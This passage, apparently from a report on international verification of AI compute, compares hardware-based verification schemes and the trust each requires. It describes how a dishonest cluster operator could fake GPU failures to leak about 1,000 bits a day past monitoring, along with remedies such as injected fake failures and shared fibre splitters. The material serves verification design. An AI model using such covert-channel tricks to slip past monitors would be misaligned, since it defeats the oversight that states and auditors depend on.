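| FlexHEG | A processor on each accelerator | The processor's design and manufacture, and its enclosure |
| Oxford report's scheme | Each state, with hardware in the other's data centres | The verification hardware and a data centre that both have verified |
| Six layers | Each state, from up to six kinds of evidence | Chip features, taps or shared clusters, depending on the layer |
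| Traffic fingerprints | An auditor who receives hashes and can ask for the data behind them | Passive optical parts and the physical monitoring of the site |

The operator can still choose when its hardware appears to fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates from Meta's failure rate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. A dishonest operator could fake that many failures and leak about 1,000 bits a day by choosing exactly when each response breaks off. One suggested remedy is for the equipment at the edge to add its own fake failures. This would make the operator's signals harder to read, but if the equipment also interrupted attestation reports, the verifiers would have more silent chips to explain.

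Splitters could also prevent some disputes between U and V. If c17's report crossed a fibre that both states were watching, each could record its arrival time on its own clock, and two honest states would agree on whether it came by 12:05. If U lied about the time, V would know but still couldn't prove it to anyone else. If the operator never sent the report, both states would record only that nothing had arrived.
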